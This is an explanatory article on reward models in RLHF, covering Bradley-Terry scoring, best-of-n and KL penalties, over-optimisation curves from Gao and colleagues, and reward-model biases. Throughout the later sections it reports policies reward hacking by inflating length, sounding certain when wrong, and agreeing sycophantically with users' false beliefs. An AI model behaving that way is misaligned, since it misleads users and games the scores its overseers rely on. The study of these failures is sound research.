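# Reward-model biases and the use of larger zero-shot language models to judge aligned models

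## What are reward models, and how is a trained model judged?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes in a prompt and a response and predicts, as a single number, how much people would like the response. Developers use reward models because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, but almost anyone can say which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which one they pick, and a language model, called the policy, then trains to produce responses that score well.

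RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes it as one stage of a longer process that also includes training on problems such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Reward models are used where no such check exists, for example to score the quality of a summary or the tone of advice. The lack of a check also makes it hard to tell whether the training succeeded.

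### From a choice between two summaries to a score

In a well-documented early case, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained language models to summarise Reddit posts (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020). One post is by a 20-year-old man about to go on his first ever date. He and a girl he met at a festival are going to cycle to the beach, and he is nervous and wants tips. One machine-written summary mentions a beach date with a girl he met a few days ago and includes his request for advice on what to bring and do. Another mentions that the date is his first, that they are cycling, and that he is nervous and excited. A labeler, a person paid to compare outputs, reads the post and both summaries and picks the one that better conveys the post to someone who will see only the summary.

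If the labeler picks the second summary, the dataset gains one entry containing the post, both summaries and the choice. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 such comparisons. The summaries came from the current policy, earlier models and the Reddit users who wrote the posts. To make the reward model, they took a language model that could already write summaries and added a small component that outputs one number instead of the next word.

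*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the same recipe to general instructions and produced OpenAI's InstructGPT. Its version has become the standard description of the process. Labelers first write good answers by hand, and the language model learns to imitate them, a step known as supervised fine-tuning. Labelers then rank sets of four to nine responses to the same prompt, and the reward model learns from every pair in each ranking, which is 36 pairs for a ranking of nine. Finally, the fine-tuned model becomes the policy and is trained to increase the score that the reward model gives its responses.

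What connects a labeler's choice to a score is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The probability that response 2 beats response 1 is then

P(y₂ beats y₁ | x) = σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the first beach summary scores 0.5 and the second 1.5, the difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts a 73% chance that the second summary will be preferred. A difference of 2 would raise that to about 88%, and a difference of zero would make it 50%.

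Training adjusts the reward model to give higher probability to the choices labelers made. For each pair, the loss, which training minimizes, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeler's choice. If the model gives the second summary a 0.73 probability of being preferred, the loss is 0.31 if the labeler picked the second summary and 1.31 if the labeler picked the first. Over tens of thousands of pairs, the score gaps widen between kinds of response when labelers agree on which is better, and stay narrow when they disagree.

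Only differences in score between responses to the same prompt carry meaning. Scores of 100.5 and 101.5 give the same probability, 0.73, as scores of 0.5 and 1.5. As Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues point out in *Helping or Herding?* (2023), even adding a different constant for every prompt doesn't change how well the model fits the data. A score of 3 for a recipe and 1.5 for the beach summary is therefore no reason to think the recipe is the better piece of writing. Researchers set the zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues, for instance, shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged 0.

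Ouyang and colleagues tested how well reward models predict people's choices by dividing their labelers into five groups and training reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of labelers in the training groups 72.4 percent of the time, and those of labelers in the group left out 69.6 percent of the time. The labelers agreed with one another on 72.6 percent of comparisons, so on ordinary responses a reward model predicts a labeler's choice about as well as another labeler would. It still misses more than a quarter of the choices, and accuracy alone does not distinguish misses caused by noisy labels from those caused by faults in the model.

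### Two ways to use the score

The simpler use is best-of-n sampling. The language model writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees the one with the highest score. This leaves the language model unchanged but uses n responses' worth of computing for every answer. Eisenstein and colleagues used n up to 64.

Even so, the responses that come out of best-of-n differ from what the model would ordinarily write, and researchers want to know by how much. Their usual measure is the KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler). Take a response from the new policy, divide its probability under the new policy by its probability under the starting model, take the logarithm, and average over many responses. The result is zero if the two behave identically and grows as the new policy favours text that the starting model would rarely have written. For best-of-n the standard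 formula is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

with natural logarithms. It gives 0.64 for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 3.17 for n = 64, so each fourfold increase in sampling buys only a modest further step away from the starting model.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula is an upper bound, although many papers had treated it as exact. The counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. As n grows, best-of-n returns the good output almost every time, and the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula keeps growing. The formula is accurate when the same response is unlikely to appear twice among the n samples, which is a fair assumption for a paragraph of free text but a poor one for a yes-or-no answer.

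Reinforcement learning changes the model. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (in the early work, one called proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) adjusts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Left to itself, this process would chase the score wherever it led, so researchers subtract a penalty for distance from the starting model. With π for the policy and π₀ for the starting model, training looks for the π that maximises

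E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The coefficient β controls the penalty for moving away from the policy's starting point, so a smaller β lets the policy move further to raise its score. Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing into one kind of output and to keep its responses close to those the reward model was trained on, where the scores are most reliable. Ouyang and colleagues included it to limit over-optimisation, which means raising the score so far that the quality people care about stalls or falls.

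The penalty limits how far the policy moves, but it does not correct errors in the score. In the exact solution of the objective, the ideal policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(r/β) and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) considers a reward model that predicts response A would beat a decent reference answer 99 percent of the time and response B would beat it 99.9 percent of the time. If the reference is already good, a person would hardly notice the difference between A and B. But B's score is 2.3 higher, so with β = 1 the ideal policy makes B about ten times as likely, relative to A, as it was before. Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned reward model can reliably tell two such responses apart, and if it cannot, this large change in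 the policy's behaviour is based on noise.

### Win rates and examiners

To judge whether a trained policy has improved, researchers usually report its win rate, the share of prompts on which an examiner prefers the policy's response to a baseline's. A policy that is as good as the baseline has a win rate of 50 percent. A win rate means little unless the baseline is named. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, the model it was trained from, 85 percent of the time, but this fell to 71 percent when Ouyang and colleagues gave the same GPT-3 a prompt with a few worked examples. Stiennon and colleagues used human-written summaries as the baseline. A model trained with human feedback won 61 percent of comparisons with those summaries, while a model ten times its size that was trained only by imitation won 43 percent.

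A win rate also depends on who or what does the judging. Researchers can ask people, use another reward model, or prompt a general language model.

People are the natural judges of a trained model, since the training is meant to serve their preferences, and both of the early OpenAI studies based their main results on human judgments. But human judgments are expensive and slow to collect. Lambert puts the price of one human preference label in 2026 at about a dollar or more, and sometimes above ten dollars per prompt. Companies that sell these labels plan their workforces weeks or months ahead. He describes a contract of about $500,000 for training data as small, with delivery typically spread over six weeks. Human judgments are also noisy. Ouyang's labelers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time, so a reliable win rate requires many comparisons.

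A second reward model can also judge the trained model, and this requires only one extra training run, no new labels, and a single scoring pass per response. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a larger reward model on the same preference data as the smaller ones they used in training, and kept it for evaluation only. On held-out summary comparisons, it matched the human choice 79.5 percent of the time, against 71.4 percent for the best of the smaller size classes. However, they suspected that the larger model might share some of the smaller models' errors because both had learned from the same data.

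For that reason they added a prompted judge, Google's PaLM 2-Large, which worked zero-shot. Here that means the judge gets instructions but no worked examples, and has not been trained on the preference data in question. (Stiennon and colleagues used the term more loosely, calling some of their baselines zero-shot although the prompts contained sample summaries.) The judge receives the prompt and both responses and is asked which response is better. Eisenstein and colleagues collected sixteen verdicts on every prompt, eight with the responses in each order, and took the majority. Lambert puts the cost of one such verdict from a strong commercial model at less than a cent, so sixteen would cost less than 16 cents.

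These prices matter because a training project needs far more than one win rate. Researchers try many values of β, and each value produces a different policy whose responses need new comparisons. A modest experiment with ten policies and a thousand prompts would cost at least $10,000 in human labels at a dollar each, and might take weeks. A prompted judge would cost less than $100 with one verdict per prompt, or less than $1,600 with sixteen. Few teams can pay for people at every step, so most runs use an automatic judge. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while labels from AI models are consistent but more biased.

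The reward model used in training also provides a readily available score, but that score cannot be neutral evidence of success. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning both search for responses that the reward model scores highly, whether those responses are good or the reward model has made a mistake. Beirami and colleagues proved that the response selected by best-of-n beats a fresh response from the starting model at most n/(n + 1) of the time. When ties are rare, the win rate computed from the reward model's own scores is close to that limit, which is 94 percent for n = 16. This is because the sixteen candidates and their opponent are seventeen draws from the same model, and each is equally likely to have the top score. Even random scores would therefore produce a 94 percent win rate, although the responses would be no better than before.

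## What happens when a model is optimised hard against a reward model?

To see how optimisation affects quality, researchers need a second measure that the model is not optimised against. Human labels are too expensive for plotting quality across the full range of optimisation, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses another reward model in place of human labelers.

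### A reward model plays the human

Gao and colleagues took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as their "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher score as preferred, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, once by best-of-n and once by PPO, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model. The gold model replaces the people whose preferences an ordinary reward model is trained to predict, and its scores cost almost nothing.

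The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed with it at first, levelled off, and then fell.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge", which has a gold score of 0.48. With 100 samples, it picked a sentence about a tornado. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score dropped to −0.34. With 30,000 samples, it picked a description of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. Gold scores for single prompts vary irregularly like this, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many prompts.

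The gold model scores the pothole above the sponge, so it has errors of its own. These don't matter within the experiment, where its scores are correct by definition. But Gao and colleagues therefore measured only the damage caused by the proxy disagreeing with the gold model, not any further damage caused by the gold model disagreeing with people. They also warn that reward models may resemble one another too closely for results from the synthetic setting to carry over to human labels.

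### Two curves and their peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting model. Gao and colleagues found that two simple formulas fit the average gold reward R, measured from the starting model's average:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The coefficients a and b are fitted separately for each method. Roughly, a sets how fast quality improves at first, and b sets how strongly the decline offsets that improvement.

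The gain peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2b·d, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b). The gain returns to zero at d = a/b, which is twice the distance and four times the KL of the peak. For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b·log d − b, which is zero when log d = a/b − 1. The peak is therefore at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the gain is b·d. The gain returns to zero at d = exp(a/b), which is about 2.7 times the distance and 7.4 times the KL of the peak.

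If a = 1 and b = 0.2 for best-of-n (coefficients invented for illustration), the gain peaks at 1.25, where d = 2.5 and the KL is 6.25. By the standard formula for best-of-n, that KL corresponds to about 1,400 samples. The gain falls to zero at a KL of 25, which would take roughly 200 billion samples per prompt to reach, so best-of-n would become computationally infeasible long before it lost all its gain. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this limit, because each update starts from the policy that the last one produced. Without a penalty, its KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

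Gao and colleagues chose the formulas by trying several, not by deriving them. The one for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the start of optimisation, where its slope is infinite. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 samples (a KL of about 6), but it also predicted the gold scores up to 60,000 samples (a KL of about 10).

KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, because reinforcement learning requires far more of it both to reach the peak gold score and to overoptimise beyond that point. The two methods look much more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning eventually peaks at a higher gold score.

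### Why noise does not explain the fall

An obvious explanation for the fall is that the proxy is noisy. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed with mean zero. Among responses with proxy score c, the average gold score is then

E[X | X + Z = c] = c · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If the two variances are equal, a response with a proxy score of 2 has an average gold score of 1, and a response with a proxy score of 4 has an average gold score of 2, so half of the apparent gain is noise. Noise of this kind makes the gain in gold score smaller than the gain in proxy score, but the average gold score still rises with the proxy score, however far the selection goes. The fall that Gao and colleagues observed must therefore have another cause.

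One possible explanation is heavy-tailed noise, in which extreme errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that such errors can wipe out the whole gain if they are independent of the response's quality. Almost all the highest-scoring responses then have enormous errors, and their average quality is no better than the starting model's. To test a real reward model, they used the open model Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, a small open language model. The scores looked close to normally distributed. Kwa and colleagues therefore think Gao's result comes from errors that depend on the response's quality, though they allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

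The dependence between a proxy's error and a response's true quality can be subtle. In one example, quality follows a standard normal distribution. The proxy is exact for responses more than one standard deviation from the average, and has noise with a standard deviation of 2 for the rest. The errors average zero at every level of quality. Yet responses that score above 1 on the proxy have an average quality of about 0.74, while those that score above 3 have an average of only about 0.34, because most of them are middling responses whose scores were raised by noise.

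Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to optimisation moving the policy outside the limited range of responses the proxy learned from. A feature such as length may correlate with quality in the training data and keep earning a higher score long after it has stopped helping. On this reading, b measures how badly the proxy performs on unfamiliar responses. Gao and colleagues did not think their models could deliberately manipulate a reward model, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that can.

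Optimising against an imperfect proxy doesn't necessarily lower the gold reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest case, a proxy that differs from the gold reward only by a constant. Such a proxy ranks every response correctly, so best-of-n does no harm. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) describe four ways the gold reward can change as optimisation increases: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and immediate decline.

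The proxy's accuracy on the responses it scores highest matters most. In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues built a proxy that matched the gold reward everywhere except among its top-scoring responses, where a higher proxy score meant a lower gold reward. As n grew, best-of-n first improved the gold reward and then reduced it. When they confined the fault to the top 5 percent of responses, a test on ordinary responses would have found the proxy right 95 percent of the time. Even then, a gentler selection rule beat plain best-of-n by 10 percent from about 50 samples on. That is about where one would expect trouble, since 50 samples have a 92 percent chance of including at least one response from the faulty 5 percent.

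The same rise and fall occurs with newer kinds of reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a training run on medical questions in which the reward came from grading responses against a rubric, a written list of criteria. On a separate set of medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240, then averaged 28.2 percent over steps 400 to 600, while the proxy score kept rising to 72 percent. In a similar run on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

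### Reward-model size, data, policy size and the KL penalty

Larger proxy reward models withstood optimisation better. With the policy and the amount of data fixed, b fell roughly logarithmically as the proxy grew, and for reinforcement learning a single value of a fitted every size. Researchers can therefore predict the peak for a larger reward model by training a few small ones and fitting the trend.

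More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference to the gold score, while training on 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially.

Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started out better and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at nearly the same KL and showed nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The larger policy was therefore no quicker to exploit the proxy, although two sizes are weak evidence for a trend.

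They found that the KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at any given KL but did not measurably improve the gold score. In practice, it worked like stopping training early. They cautioned that this could depend heavily on the training settings, and later work suggests that the path a policy takes during training does matter. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares a weaker penalty with reference resets, in which the current policy periodically replaces the starting model in the penalty term. In theory, k rounds with resets are equivalent to dividing the penalty coefficient β by k. The proxy reward matched this prediction, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets.

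Another remedy is to collect fresh labels on the current policy's responses and train a new reward model before going further. Gao and colleagues worked out what their curve implies for this. If a and b stay the same in every round and the distances simply add up, k rounds of length d/k give

k · (d/k)(a − b·log(d/k)) = d(a − b·log d + b·log k),

so the new labels add b·d·log k to the gold reward. Because of the logarithm, each further round adds less than the one before. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes experiments by Wolf and colleagues that fit this: retraining slowed over-optimisation, with smaller and smaller gains over successive rounds.

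### How far a given amount of data allows

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

The best of m independent draws from a normal distribution lies about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the mean. A policy with a KL budget of K can pick roughly the best of e^K responses, so it gains about √(2K), which is the square-root rise at the start of Gao's curves. The comparison data impose a second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and give no information about the rest. If a fraction p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt, the policy can at best choose the top one among about 2pM, for a gain of about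 √(2 log(2pM)). The lower of the two limits applies.

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to supply the gold scores, and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 samples on 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest gold reward each proxy reached. They fitted a straight line between that peak and √log M. The line accounted for 99.2 percent of the variation with the smallest proxy, 98.9 with the middle one and 97.2 with the largest. When they added noise that flipped about a third of the labels, the figures for the two smaller proxies were about 95 to 96 percent.

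The evidence that peaks grow very slowly with data is strong, because a straight line in M accounted for only 57 percent of the variation with the smallest proxy. The evidence for the square root is weaker. Plain log M fitted the smallest proxy almost equally well (99.0 percent), and slightly better when the labels were noisy. The statistical tests clearly favoured the square root only with the two larger proxies and clean labels. The experiments added data only by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons each, so they can't separate the value of more comparisons from the value of more varied prompts. They used no human labels, and they optimised with best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses that imitates the ideal policy, not with reinforcement learning.

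The law implies that the KL budget should grow with log(pM). A smaller budget misses possible gains, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. The KL of best-of-n is about log n − 1, so the number of samples worth drawing grows at most in proportion to the number of comparisons. The exact budget remains uncertain, because p is unknown and the policies that Aouad and colleagues could construct reach their guaranteed gain at half the ceiling's budget or less. The returns to data are clearer. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the labelling cost by 500 and raises √log M from 2.5 to 3.6.

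### Methods without a separate reward model

If the trouble comes from optimising against a faulty reward model, one might hope to escape it by not training one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does this. It takes the e^(r/β) formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty and turns it round, to give the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

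The last term cancels in a comparison of two responses to the same prompt. DPO can therefore put this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss and train the policy directly on the labelled pairs, using the policy's own probabilities in place of a reward model.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of β. As the KL divergence grew, win rates rose and then fell. With a weak KL constraint, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model began to over-optimise almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO.

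Gao's curve for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But Rafailov and colleagues note that a quadratic in d, the form of Gao's best-of-n curve, fitted about as well. Their data support a rise and fall in win rate but don't show which of Gao's two formulas describes it better.

DPO doesn't use a reward model to score unfamiliar responses, so the fall must have another explanation. Rafailov and colleagues point out that very different policies can fit the labelled pairs equally well. For example, a prompt might have three possible responses and two contradictory labels, one preferring the first response to the second and the other preferring the second to the first. The loss is at its minimum when the policy splits its probability evenly between those two, but also when it puts nearly all its probability on the third response, which no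 labeler has seen. Real datasets cover a tiny share of the possible responses, so training can move probability onto a wide range of text that nobody has rated.

Over-optimisation is hard to detect from training statistics. For DPO and SLiC, Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relation between a model's win rate and how accurately its implied rewards predicted the labels. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) found that DPO's win rate rose for a few passes through the data and then dropped substantially with every base model they tried. The version of the model with the lowest loss on held-out pairs was not the best one. Stopping at the peak win rate requires examining the model's responses.

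Rafailov and colleagues had no gold reward, so they asked GPT-4 Turbo to compare each policy's summaries with those in the dataset on 256 prompts, showing each pair in random order. A win rate from 256 prompts has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so small differences between neighbouring versions could be noise, but the same rise and fall across many runs is unlikely to be chance. Bias is harder to rule out, because these win rates are correct only as far as GPT-4 Turbo prefers what people prefer, whereas Gao's gold scores are correct by definition. If GPT-4 Turbo liked whatever the policies had learned to overdo, the true peak in quality came earlier than the measured one.

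## Which surface features do reward models reward by mistake?

Policies trained hard against a reward model tend to overdo the same few surface features, which are properties that can change without any change in quality. For example, their answers grow longer and agree more often with users who are wrong. Reward models learn to reward these features because they correlate with people's choices in the preference data.

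### How a weak link becomes a shortcut

Suppose labelers always pick the more accurate of two answers and ignore length, but accurate answers tend to be longer. The reward model can't check every fact, so it has only a rough estimate of accuracy, while it can measure length exactly. Length therefore helps it predict the labels. To put invented numbers on this, let accuracy and length each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and let the estimate of accuracy contain independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The best linear prediction of accuracy, with everything measured from its average, is then

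0.43 × estimated accuracy + 0.29 × length.

Making an answer three standard deviations longer raises its score as much as making it two standard deviations more accurate. The scoring formula fails once a policy learns to add length without adding accuracy. Collecting more labels of the same kind would not change its weights.

In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) analyse the problem for DPO and similar methods, using a simplified class of policies. They describe two ways an irrelevant feature can gain weight: preferred responses may have more of it on average, or it may correlate with the features that matter. In a summary, *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026) stress that this happens even with unlimited data and no mistaken labels, so careful labelling alone can't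 prevent it.

Optimisation then amplifies small biases. If people choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 55.7 percent of the time, the odds are 1.26 to 1, so a Bradley-Terry reward model scores the longer answer 0.23 higher. Under the e^(r/β) formula, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of a long answer by 1.26^(1/β). With β = 0.1, that factor is about 10, so a model that wrote long answers half the time before optimisation would write them 91 percent of the time afterwards.

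Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a general version of this result. If the starting model shows a feature in a share p of its responses, and those responses score higher than the rest by an average of Δ, then under weak optimisation the share changes by roughly

p(1 − p) · Δ / β.

The change is largest when the starting model shows the feature about half the time, and close to zero when it almost never does. Under strong optimisation, the extremes matter more than the average gap, because a few very high-scoring responses can dominate. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* argues that optimisation moves towards surface features because extra length or a more deferential format is easier to produce than better reasoning.

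### How much of the reward gain was length?

The classic measurements come from *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human comparisons of long answers to questions, Stack contains technical questions with answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD contains dialogues in which a language model was prompted to write good and bad replies.

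| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before and after PPO, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

To get the last row, Singhal and colleagues grouped the answers by length into buckets 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or part of a word) and compared rewards before and after training within each bucket. On WebGPT, answers of similar length scored hardly better after training than before, so length accounted for 98 percent of the gain. It accounted for 73 percent on RLCD and 47 percent on Stack, where the starting model's answers were already close to the length limit.

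On WebGPT and Stack, few answers from before training were similar in length to those from after it, which makes the comparison fragile, so Singhal and colleagues repeated it with a stronger KL penalty. The share not due to length rose to 15 percent on WebGPT and 57 percent on Stack, and fell to 19 percent on RLCD. The method also attributes the effect of any useful information in the extra words to length, so these figures don't show that the extra text was worthless.

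A second experiment replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. Policies trained this way beat the starting model 56 percent of the time on WebGPT, 59 percent on Stack and 64 percent on RLCD. Policies trained with real reward models did so 58, 58 and 63 percent of the time. The judges were prompted OpenAI models, which may favour longer answers, but that can't fully explain the wins. Taking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave longer text than the length-only policy on WebGPT and RLCD, yet won only 48 and 52 percent of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty forced the policy to lengthen its answers by being more descriptive, since repetitive padding would have moved it further from the starting model.

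Reward models seem to have learned to favor longer answers from a minority of easy examples, which would explain why their scores correlate with length at 0.72 even though the labels favor the longer answer in only 55.7 percent of pairs. Singhal and colleagues followed individual training pairs and found that the models gave both answers similar scores in most of them. The few pairs that the models ranked confidently and correctly were mostly ones where the labels favored the longer answer, while their confident mistakes were mostly on pairs where the labels favored the shorter one.

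Balancing the data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often had mixed results. On WebGPT it removed the correlation with length, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5 to 52.6 percent, barely better than guessing. On RLCD the correlation stayed at 0.62. The method succeeded on Stack, where the new policy's answers averaged 148 tokens instead of 257, and the examiners preferred them to the standard policy's answers 57 percent of the time.

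### Bold text, exclamation marks and a false hormone

Researchers studied length first, partly because it is easy to measure. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, also looked at the number of paragraphs, words repeated from the question, exclamation marks and bold text. In one example, a user asks why leaves change colour in autumn. One response correctly explains, in two plain sentences, that chlorophyll fades and other pigments become visible. The other is long, opens with "Sure!", uses bold text and attributes the colours to an invented "autumn hormone". The reward model FsfairX scored the false answer slightly higher, at −3.031 compared with −3.047 for the true one.

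That gap implies only a 50.4 percent chance that people would prefer the false answer, which is close to even. But best-of-n picks the highest-scoring answer no matter how small the gap is, so it would return the false answer.

On a standard benchmark, the reward model FsfairX picked the better response 95 percent of the time when it was the longer one and 78 percent of the time when it was the shorter one. It was right 91 percent of the time when the better response had more exclamation marks and 71 percent when it had fewer. The two groups of prompts differ in other ways, so surface features may not account for the whole gap. A 70-billion-parameter reward model scored 97 and 96 percent on the same two length groups, which suggests a strong length bias is avoidable.

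### Five reward models, five tests

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether such biases persist in good modern reward models. Three of their five models belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, including the one that led the RewardBench2 leaderboard at the time. The fourth comes from the research institute AllenAI, and the fifth is an older, weaker model from 2023 built on the language model DeBERTa.

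To test for length bias, Fein and colleagues used GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems whose answers are easy to check. They had a small Llama model attempt each problem 100 times, then took one correct and one wrong solution, averaging 171 and 184 words. The same model then rewrote the correct solution to be longer, averaging 477 words. An unbiased reward model should score the correct solution above the wrong one equally often whether the correct solution is short or long.

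| Reward model | Concise correct solution beats the wrong one | Verbose correct solution beats the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones when their lengths were similar, and its 83.7 percent reflects only a preference for longer text. The developers of the four newer models had curated the training data to remove that preference, and these models now penalize verbose solutions so heavily that a wrong answer wins more often. A correct solution should score higher than a wrong one, even if it takes 477 words to solve a school problem and may be tiresome to read. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also found that ordinary reward models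 gave markedly lower scores to longer mathematical answers.

The over-correction doesn't appear across the varied responses in RewardBench2, where the scores of all four newer models still rose with length (correlations between 0.27 and 0.47). Some of this may be legitimate, since fuller answers are often better. But the same reward model can penalise length on mathematics and reward it elsewhere, so a single adjustment for length would be wrong for some tasks.

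Fein and colleagues tested how reward models score expressed uncertainty, using four sets of questions on general knowledge, academic subjects, reasoning and mathematics. They compared plain answers with versions that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". Ideally, a plain correct answer would score highest, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong answer. Instead, hedging a correct answer made the reward models much less likely to score it above a plain wrong one. Their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points, ranging from 9.4 for DeBERTa to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. On the mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored a hedged correct answer above a plain wrong one only 26.5 percent of the time. A policy trained on such scores would learn to sound certain whether or not it was right.

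Fein and colleagues measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy, by adding a user's suggestion to the question, such as "I think the answer is" followed by one of the options. They kept only questions that the reward model answered correctly without the suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models switched to it 24 percent (Skywork-Qwen-8B) to 63 percent (DeBERTa) of the time. AllenAI's model switched 58 percent of the time.

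Some of DeBERTa's apparent deference to the user may be instability. When the user suggested the correct answer that DeBERTa had already chosen without help, DeBERTa kept it only 60 percent of the time. AllenAI's model did so 99.6 percent of the time, so its errors look much more like real deference.

A reward model's preference for agreement carries over to the responses it selects. Shapira and colleagues took a set of questions in which the user held a false belief, wrote 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. As n grew, best-of-n selection made a separate model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others.

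The position of the correct answer in a question's list of options also affected reward models' accuracy. Fein and colleagues moved the correct option through positions A to D and found that accuracy varied, with standard deviations from 0.8 to 27.7 points. DeBERTa favoured the last option, and the other four models favoured the first over the last.

In their fifth test, Fein and colleagues examined whether reward models favour the writing style of particular language models. They took 4,800 responses to real users' prompts, measured how much more probable each one was under a given language model than under nine others, and correlated that figure with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but all five reward models favoured text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37.

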